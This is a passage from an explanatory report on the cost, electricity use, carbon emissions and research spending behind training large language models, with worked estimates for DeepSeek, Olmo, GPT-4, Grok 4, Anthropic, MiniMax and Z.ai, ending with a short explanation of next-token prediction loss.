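The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so this is an estimate of what the final run would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek says the estimate excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster's 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $80 million at $40,000 each. SemiAnalysis compared the $6 million to the price of one part in a product, and estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

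The $5.6 million is believable for what it covers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, though DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the size of the model and its training data.

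DeepSeek's V3 cost little to train mainly because the run was small, using about a thirtieth of the reference run's computation. DeepSeek's price per FLOP was not especially low. At that price, the reference run would cost about $162 million, which is well within the cost range for that run.

The even lower figure of $294,000 is for R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason through problems before answering. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), again at $2 an hour, it consists of:

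- $202,000 for R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone
- $10,000 for creating training examples
- $82,000 for R1 itself

DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3's base model, and the $294,000 does not include the cost of training that model. Adding it brings the total to about $5.9 million, twenty times as much. DeepSeek also left out its preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the pay of the people who checked some of the training examples.

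When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, many readers would have missed that DeepSeek's $294,000 covered only the last stage of training and left out the much larger cost of V3. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented $294,000 and 512 chips as what it had taken to train the model. A Reuters story on CTV News compared the figure with the much higher ones reported for American companies. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* claimed that it appeared to have "completely shot down" Amodei's projection that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion, but Amodei was talking about the largest future models, and R1 is much smaller. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* correctly noted that the figure did not include V3.

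### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the largest runs cost more

DeepSeek showed that a model of a given ability can be trained for much less money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares its V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and was no better. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama would cost about $62 million and training V3 about $5.6 million. V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for much of the saving, since each token passes through 37 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in Llama.

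Chips also improve. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year, or five times as much after five years. In 2026, rising rental prices cancelled out this gain for anyone renting an H100, so any savings had to come from better methods.

Magic claims an unusually large improvement in methods, with pretraining more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading models with publicly available parameters. Its $0.5 million run matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its $4 million run beat all the public base models it tested. Magic estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million. It attributes the gain to dozens of changes to model design, training procedure and choice of data.

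Magic is reporting on its own work. It compared the models by how well they predict text it had kept out of its training data, which is a less direct test than having them do useful tasks. Some of that text was Magic's own code, and the company chose its training data to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news. The advantage also varies with the test. Compared with V4 Pro, Magic needed 45 times less compute to do equally well on research papers and 127 times less on solutions to maths problems. An outside company, Fireworks, helped verify the rival models' scores, but that does not confirm how much compute Magic used.

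Smaller gains by other developers make some improvement plausible. According to Magic's reading of their results, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. Magic had no access to the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT, so its comparison is weak evidence of whether Magic is ahead of the largest laboratories.

The largest runs cost more despite these savings because developers use better methods and cheaper chips to build more capable models instead of cutting their budgets. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only 38% a year. At those rates, costs would grow 3.6-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues found slower growth, partly because their study starts in 2016, before the period the fivefold figure covers. Their 38% figure also leaves out the one-off savings from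 switching to less precise arithmetic.

A developer that needs a tenth of the compute for a given result can save 90% of the money, or train a better model for the same amount. Companies competing to have the best model have a strong reason to train the better one. Magic, for example, reported matching a leading public model for half a million dollars. By then it had already spent eight times as much on its next run, and it said it would keep scaling up.

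## Working out how much electricity a training run uses

Chip-hours give the electricity used in a training run as well as its cost. The calculation needs the power that each chip draws, plus the power for everything around it:

electricity ≈ chip-hours × power per chip × equipment overhead × PUE

The equipment overhead covers the rest of each server, such as its ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the switches that connect the servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the building's overhead. It is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every kWh used for computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

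PUE measures only how efficient the building is. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that PUE counts the electricity used by the 12 fan modules in Nvidia's H100 server as computing.

### Why 1.4 kilowatts per chip

An H100 draws at most 700 watts. A server with eight of them has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from larger groups of servers, and found that even demanding training runs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power, or about 970 watts per GPU.

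Epoch AI adds 14% for switches and other equipment outside the servers, which brings the total to 1.1 kilowatts per H100. It uses a PUE of 1.4, but that is for a data centre at full load, and the average over a year is usually lower. The think tank Brookings estimates that servers use about 75% of the electricity at large AI data centres, which implies a PUE of about 1.17 if other equipment again adds 14%. These PUEs give 1.55 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100, so 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable round figure.

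### The reference run's electricity and its bill

The reference run takes 80 million H100-hours:

80,000,000 hours × 1.4 kilowatts = 112,000,000 kWh

The training run uses 112 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, or 112 million kWh. An average American home uses about 11,000 kWh a year, so the run uses as much as about 10,000 homes do in a year. On 100,000 H100s, it would draw 140 megawatts for 33 days.

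At 1.3 or 1.55 kilowatts per chip, the run uses 104 or 124 GWh. Utilisation matters about as much. At 30% instead of 35%, the run needs 94 million chip-hours and up to 132 GWh, though chips that do less arithmetic per second also draw somewhat less power. Newer chips reduce the total. Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 watts, so if the overheads grow in proportion, each B200-hour uses about 2 kWh, and the reference run's 35 million B200-hours would use about 70 GWh.

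Epoch AI assumed an electricity price of $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh in its cost estimate for Grok 4. At those prices, electricity for the reference run costs $9 million to $22 million. At 10 cents per kWh, running an H100 for an hour takes 14 cents of electricity, about 5% of the hourly rental price of $2.74 in October 2026. For a company that owns its chips, the run's electricity at 10 cents per kWh costs $11 million, on top of $117 million in lost hardware value. Electricity is then 9% of the total, the same share that Cottier and colleagues found on average for earlier models.

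Even if the price of electricity doubled, the run would cost only about a tenth more. Getting enough power in one place is harder than paying for it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably be able to pay for the power too. Its example is xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. That much power would be just enough for the reference run on 100,000 H100s.

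### What developers have reported

An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on the French supercomputer Jean Zay in 2022. The training run's reported electricity use of 433 megawatt-hours (MWh, or thousands of kWh) was calculated rather than metered. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) multiplied 1.08 million hours on A100 GPUs by the chip's rated power of 400 watts. The result leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

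Luccioni and colleagues also measured the power of the part of the supercomputer that trained BLOOM. It drew 27 kilowatts with the servers off, another 64 with the servers on but idle, and 109 more during training, or 200 in total. They count the first two as idle consumption, which adds 257 MWh and brings their estimate for the run to 690 MWh. That estimate is probably too high, because 200 kilowatts for 118 days comes to only about 570 MWh. A chip's rated power already includes what it draws when idle, so adding the idle consumption counts some of the electricity twice.

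The figure for Apertus 70B, the Swiss model from 2025, also rests on an assumption. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 5 GWh, from 4,096 chip modules drawing 560 watts each for 90 days. They had capped each module's power at 660 watts. Each module includes a GPU and an ordinary processor. The estimate covers only computing, not cooling. Counting only the 6 million GPU-hours of the main run, without interruptions, would give 3.4 GWh.

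The team's next model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), took about 1.1 GWh, calculated by the same method. The developers continued training the existing models instead of starting again, so the 1.1 GWh is in addition to the electricity used for the first version.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has measured the power its chips draw during training. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, recorded the power drawn by the GPUs in one server several times a second throughout each run and scaled the figure up to cover all the servers. The final training runs for the institute's OLMo models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, used 913 MWh. The team calls its estimates a lower bound because it measured only the GPUs.

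Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) filled this gap for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, they multiplied the measured GPU power by 1.74 to account for other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The final runs took 1.49 million H100-hours and 1,947 MWh, or 1.3 kWh per chip-hour. This is the best public check on the figure of 1.4 kilowatts, although the 1.74 is an estimate. Applying the same factor to the older OLMo models would raise their total from 913 MWh to about 1,600 MWh.

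Olmo 3 also shows that power per chip can vary between stages of training. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generated attempts at problems and drew about 600 watts each. Others adjusted the model, but spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for those attempts and drew 130 to 220 watts each. The later post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was mostly reinforcement learning, so it used about 1.0 kWh per chip-hour, compared with 1.35 for training the base model. It used 98 MWh in total, which was 17 times as much as for the version without long reasoning, but about 6% as much as for the base model.

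### Outside estimates for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, an older GPU with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and a rated power of 300 watts. If the chips ran at 20% of peak speed, the model's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would have taken about 3.4 million chip-hours. At 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatts per chip, including overheads, the run would have used 1.0 to 1.7 GWh. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 1.066 GWh for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that was trained on Google's own chips and took about twice as much computation as GPT-3.

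For GPT-4, NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, cites an estimate of 50 GWh from the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, which says that training took about 25,000 A100s running for about 100 days. This can be checked against the power of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates 19 megawatts, and over 95 days:

19 megawatts × 95 days × 24 hours ≈ 43,000 MWh = 43 GWh

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI, gives 22 megawatts for GPT-4, which would bring the training run to 50 GWh. But both figures are for peak power, and a cluster does not always run at its peak. BLOOM was trained on the same type of chip, and its 384 GPUs drew a measured 200 kilowatts, or 0.52 kilowatts each. At that rate, GPT-4's 60 million chip-hours would take 31 GWh. The true figure is probably between 30 and 50 GWh.

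Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity. It starts from 246 million H100-hours at 700 watts, assumes that the chips averaged three-quarters of this power, and multiplies by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by a PUE of 1.2. The result is about 1.3 kWh per chip-hour, close to the figure for Olmo 3. At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken 400 million chip-hours and used about 510 GWh.

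Comparisons with everyday energy use can be confusing. Ostrovsky writes that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans needs in a year. The same 310 GWh would supply about 28,000 homes for a year, at 11,000 kWh per home. Both comparisons are correct, because the figure for the town includes petrol, heating fuel and industrial energy use, while the figure for homes includes only household electricity.

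| Model | Chip | Chip-hours | Electricity | kWh per chip-hour | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | A100 | 1.08 million | 0.43 GWh | 0.40 | GPUs at rated power |
| Apertus 70B | GH200 | 8.8 million | 5 GWh | 0.56 | Chip modules at an assumed power |
| Olmo 3 (final runs) | H100 | 1.49 million | 1.9 GWh | 1.31 | Measured GPUs, estimated overheads |
| GPT-4 | A100 | 60 million | 50 GWh | 0.83 | Outside estimate |
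| Grok 4 | H100 | 246 million | 310 GWh | 1.26 | Outside estimate with all overheads |

Training Apertus seems to have used less than half as much electricity per chip-hour as training Olmo 3, although the GPUs are similar. Most of the difference comes from what each developer counted.

### How estimates go wrong

Many estimates use a chip's or server's rated power because nobody recorded the actual power during training. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates from rated power were off by 27% to 37%. Their formula, which predicts a server's power from how much arithmetic it does, was off by about 11%.

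Leaving out equipment makes an estimate too low. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) multiplies GPU-hours by the power of the GPU and the PUE, leaving out the rest of the server. For an H100, this method gives 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 kWh per chip-hour, about a third less than the 1.3 for Olmo 3. Using the rated power of the whole server instead gives an estimate about a third too high.

Power draw also changes during a run. While the Allen Institute was training one of its models, the average GPU drew over 600 watts, but just over 100 each time the program saved a copy of the model. Morrison and colleagues warn that a single run can cause thousands of these sudden drops, which are hard for a power grid to handle when tens of thousands of chips pause together. These drops affect an energy estimate less than long interruptions, during which servers stay on without doing useful work.

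The best-known mistake came from misunderstanding how the training was done. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs to find a better one. David Patterson and colleagues at Google, where the search had taken place, later showed that the estimate was far too high. It assumed that the program had trained every candidate at full size, when the search had used a much smaller task, and that the chips and data centre were less efficient than Google's. Many people also quoted the number as the emissions from training a typical model, although developers rarely run such searches. Strubell has since co-written both Allen Institute studies and the paper by Newkirk and colleagues, all of which rely on measured power.

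### Why carbon emissions depend on the grid

The emissions from a training run's electricity are the kWh it uses multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide released per kWh. BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and Luccioni and colleagues used an intensity of 57 grams per kWh. BLOOM's 433 MWh caused about 25 tonnes of emissions. They report that Meta's OPT, a model of about the same size, used less electricity (324 MWh) but caused 70 tonnes.

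The Allen Institute trained two versions of an early model with 7 billion parameters. One used 114 MWh in Australia. *OLMo* (2024) assumes that electricity there causes 610 grams of emissions per kWh, which gives a total of about 70 tonnes. The other used 149 MWh on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on renewable electricity, so the institute counted its emissions as zero.

For larger runs, the choice of grid can affect emissions more than any improvement in the chips. Grok 4 trained mainly on electricity from gas turbines, which emit about 490 grams per kWh, so Epoch AI estimates emissions of about 150,000 tonnes. On the French grid, the same 310 GWh would have caused about 18,000 tonnes. The reference run would cause about 55,000 tonnes on gas and 6,400 in France.

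An outsider who does not know where a model was trained can therefore get its emissions badly wrong. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with a published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. *Position* (2026) also finds, in a worked example for DeepSeek-V3, that the grid is the largest source of uncertainty, followed by how heavily the chips are used.

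Some comparisons deliberately ignore where each model was trained. *LLaMA* applies the American average emissions of 385 grams per kWh to every model, including BLOOM. This allows a fair comparison of the models' electricity use, but the results are not their actual emissions.

Making the hardware also causes emissions, and these are a larger share of the total when the electricity is clean. For BLOOM, they were about 11 of 50 tonnes. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) includes them in its estimate of 21 tonnes for a small model also trained on Jean Zay, or about 37 grams per H100-hour. The figure for Grok 4 is over 600 grams per H100-hour, even without counting manufacturing.

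### What the EU AI Act requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on each model. Under Annex XI, this must include the computation used for training, the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

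The developer must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but does not have to publish it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. *Position* checked five base models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that GPU-hours were disclosed for four but energy use for only one.

Allowing estimates is sensible because a company that rents its chips may have no access to a meter. But an estimate that covers only the GPUs can be less than half of one that covers the whole data centre. The figures will therefore be hard to compare unless the Commission uses its power under the Act to set a common method of calculation.

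### How much power the largest runs could need by 2030

The power needed to train the largest models, meaning the five with the most training compute at any time, has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.8 megawatts for GPT-3, 19 for GPT-4 and 110 for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

Computation has grown about twice as fast as power, for three reasons. Over ten years, chips became about 12 times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic brought a further 8-fold saving, and training runs became 4 times as long. Longer runs lower the power needed but not the total electricity.

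In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The low end roughly continues the past trend. For example, at 2.2-fold growth a year, 100 megawatts becomes 5.2 gigawatts in five years. The high end assumes growth of up to 2.9-fold a year. EPRI notes that many runs already last more than 100 days, and that companies do not want to wait much longer for a new model. If computation keeps growing but runs stop getting longer, developers need more chips running at once.

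The forecast depends mainly on training compute continuing to grow four- to fivefold a year, and there are already signs that it may not. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier runs used about that much. On H100s over 100 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP would draw an average of 47 megawatts, about a tenth of the 450 megawatts that the largest run would draw by December 2026 if power had kept growing 2.2-fold a year since Grok 3.

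The forecast could still be right, because it concerns the largest run anywhere. A small run can also need a lot of power if the developer wants to finish quickly. With 300,000 H100s, the reference run would take only 11 days but draw 420 megawatts. Smaller runs use less electricity in total, but they reduce peak power only if developers don't use more chips to finish sooner.

Construction has so far kept pace with the forecast. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the electrical power of the computing equipment in the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. However, companies also use these data centres for experiments and for running finished models, so a data centre of several gigawatts would not prove that anyone had carried out a training run of that size.

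The supply of electricity could also set a limit, though the forecast does not model shortages in detail. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Developers could get around local limits by training one model at several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done. This would spread the demand over several grids without reducing it.

Costs could stop the growth sooner. According to EPRI, clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if computation keeps growing at its past rate, and developers will pay that only if larger runs keep producing more valuable models. The low end of the forecast seems more plausible than the high end. The largest run could well draw less than 4 gigawatts if more developers find that they can reach the frontier with 10^26 FLOP or less.

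## Adding experiments, staff and unreleased models to the bill

Besides the final training run, a developer pays for the computation that comes before it and the people who plan it. OpenAI seems to have spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute budget on the final training runs of the models it released.

### What comes before the final run

Developers try new ideas on small models first, because a mistake in a large run wastes a lot of money. Together, 100 trials that each use 1% of the final run's computation take as much computation as the final run itself. Denain and Wu list other uses of research compute, including basic research, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Some jobs also fail, and chips sit idle while engineers look for the fault.

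Generating synthetic data can take fairly little computation. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, so 10 trillion tokens take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 2% of the reference run's computation, though generating them takes a larger share of the chip-hours. An unreleased model, such as one of the three in Anthropic's loss curves, can cost as much as a released one.

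From only a few cases, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing older models took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much computation as the full model, so that project used at least 1.14 times the computation of its final run. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took about 63% of the computation, so the total was about 2.7 times the final run. Meta's OPT team estimated its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

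### Epoch AI's study of three companies

In March 2026, Denain and Wu extended an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, and their share-offering documents state how much they spent on computing for research and development. Both have also published most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the final runs. The method has four steps:

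1. Take a company's research compute spending over 12 months.
2. Match it to the models released over 12 months starting one quarter later, because a company pays for research some months before a release. For MiniMax, spending from October 2024 to September 2025 goes with the models released in 2025.
3. Estimate the FLOP for each model's pretraining and post-training, counting a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.
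4. Convert the FLOP to a rental cost and divide it by the spending.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

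All three spent less than half of the money on the final runs of released models, even though OpenAI's budget was 23 to 35 times as large as the others'. Similarly, IBM spent a fifth of the money for its small Granite model on the final pretraining run.

The exact shares are much less certain. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation and rental price. Each simulation applied the same two values to every model, so errors in them do not average out across models. Without the Hailuo video models, the 90% range for MiniMax's share is 6.4% to 23.5%. If the estimate for Z.ai is about as uncertain, its share could be from 6% to 24%. The study also gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage two to five times as expensive.

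One video model, Hailuo 02, has a large effect on MiniMax's share. Denain and Wu's central estimate for its training cost is $18 million, but their 90% range runs from $5 million to $51 million, and the upper end exceeds the table's $32 million for all of MiniMax's final runs. They find the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. That figure is a minimum because the calculation removes the cost of training these models but leaves the research behind them in the total.

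The spending totals are also uncertain. In a separate breakdown based on the same documents, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If so, the company spent more than $141 million over the full 12 months, and the share it spent on final runs is below 22.6%. Z.ai's total includes only fees paid to outside computing providers, so counting the hardware it owns could lower its share as well.

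Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because engineers work to keep the chips busy during a final run, while experiments involve more waiting and debugging. If final runs take 10% of the money and reach 35% utilisation, and everything else reaches 20%, the final runs perform 16% of the FLOP.

Even so, the final run's share of computation at the three companies is far below the 45% or so that Cottier and colleagues' median implies. This is probably mainly because Cottier and colleagues counted only the work towards one model, while a company's research budget also pays for abandoned projects and ideas for later models. The company-wide shares are therefore the better guide to what a developer needs to stay in business at the frontier. If the reference run cost $219 million and was a company's only final run that year, shares of 9.6% to 22.6%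 would imply a research compute budget of between $1.0 billion and $2.3 billion.

### Hardware, staff and energy

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of research staff for four models (GPT-3, OPT, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). They counted the contributors listed for each model and assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of full-time hours on it, except for Gemini. They put the cost of a full-time employee at $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000, including equity pay (company shares or options). The table gives the range across the four models.

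| | With equity pay | Without equity pay |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost $90 million, compared with $40 million for hardware and energy in the final run. If hardware was 47% to 64% of the total, developing GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million. Staff accounted for a similar share of the cost of GPT-3, which had 25 listed contributors compared with 284 for GPT-4, because hardware spending grew along with the team.

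Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusual. Google lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, and its own chips cost it less than GPUs would. For any model, a list of contributors is weak evidence of how many hours they worked. The estimates also leave out data centre employees, the cost of acquiring data, and the pay of annotators and outside experts.

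### What company accounts show

Company accounts give actual spending, though for the whole company instead of one model. Epoch AI's breakdown divides the operating expenses of three companies as follows:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
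| Running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year and implies $6.8 billion for all computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives $7.3 billion from Anthropic's draft prospectus, so the projections were fairly close.

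Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the prospectus the company filed in October for its stock market listing. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to Claude. The outlet estimates that the rest, at least $5.93 billion or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Those three uses took about half of a much smaller total in the first half of 2025.

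Staff cost far less than compute. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Personnel cost $4.8 billion, or 14% of operating expenses, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The workforce had grown from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

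How expensive the staff look depends mostly on equity pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic has granted employees restricted stock units, a promise of shares that depends on the listing going ahead, and will record no expense for them until it does. If the listing had happened on 30 June 2026, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion for these units at once. The first-half figures therefore allow three answers to how much of the combined cost of staff and research compute went to staff:

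- Without any equity pay, staff cost about $0.9 billion, or 13%.
- With the $2.2 billion of equity pay in the accounts, they cost about $3.1 billion, or 34%.
- With the $2.9 billion for restricted stock units as well, they cost about $6.0 billion, or 50%.

The middle figure is within Cottier and colleagues' range of 29% to 49%, but the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic's personnel costs cover salespeople and managers as well as researchers, and some of the $2.9 billion is for work done before 2026.

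For OpenAI, only total spending on computing is available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that the company spent $16 billion in 2025 and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. These totals include running ChatGPT and other products, so they don't give a useful upper limit on spending on computing for research.

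### Why accounts cannot give the cost of one model

Company accounts divide spending by period and purpose, but the cost of a model builds up over several periods. An experiment in one year may improve three models in the next, and no accounting rule determines how much of its cost to assign to each. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic manages its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides what share goes to training, research and customers.

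If Epoch's shares of 9.6% to 22.6% applied to Anthropic's $5.93 billion total, the company would have spent $570 million to $1.3 billion on final runs in half a year. That would pay for about three to six reference runs at the October 2026 price of an H100, which seems high for a company whose 2026 models mostly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may spend a smaller share on final runs than OpenAI did in 2024, or a few exceptionally large models may account for much of the money, so little can be deduced from this calculation.

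Anthropic's own use of Claude makes the comparison even harder, because some work that would once have appeared in the accounts as engineers' salaries now appears as compute. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

A rise in spending may also reflect higher prices for computing instead of more research. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, CNN Chile reports.

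### Do followers pay less?

If most research compute goes into finding out what works, a company that learns this from its rivals should be able to skip much of the expense. Denain and Wu write that a follower can read published research, train on a leading model's outputs (distillation), or study how the model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look.

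If this argument is right, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. Suppose a leading company spends $900 million on exploration and $100 million on its final run, so the final run accounts for 10% of the total. A follower that trains a similar model for $100 million after only $200 million of exploration spends $300 million in total, 33% of it on the final run.

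MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction, while Z.ai's 12.3% is only slightly above OpenAI's 9.6%. Evidence of distillation does not clearly separate MiniMax from Z.ai. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

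Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with wide error ranges, cannot settle the matter. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the uncertain cost of Hailuo 02, and the OpenAI figure is for an earlier period than the other two. The companies also sell different products, which may need different amounts of research.

A larger problem is that the share does not measure the saving directly. If the follower in the example trained a smaller model for $30 million after the same $200 million of exploration, its share would be 13%, close to the leader's, even though it would still have skipped $700 million of exploration. So Z.ai's low share is weak evidence against the argument, and MiniMax's high share is weak evidence for it.

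Copying also costs money, and that spending may not appear under research compute. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI developers who trained models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though some of it came from customers who broke the terms in other ways.

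Followers probably save something, since they can avoid ideas that others have already seen fail. Measuring the saving would require comparing everything a leader and a follower spent before each reached the same level of performance, but companies do not publish their research spending in a form that allows this.

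## Setting up training without labels: prediction from the data itself

Pretraining on text needs no labels because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and the text already contains the correct answer.

### One sentence as six exercises

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. It might cut the sentence "Paris is the capital of France." into six words and a full stop. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

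A partly trained model might give the true tokens these probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | is | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Paris is | the | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Paris is the | capital | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Paris is the capital | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Paris is the capital of | France | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Paris is the capital of France | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model does all six exercises in one forward pass. The program stops each position from drawing on later tokens, because otherwise the model could copy the answer. A text of 4,096 tokens, the length that Apertus mostly trained on, gives about 4,096 exercises. Each exercise uses the real text, even if the model's previous prediction was wrong. If it predicted "a" after "Paris is", the next exercise still starts from "Paris is the".

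The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The average over a text is the cross-entropy:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of predictions and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the true tokens. The six losses in the table add up to 6.32, so the average is 1.05. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5.

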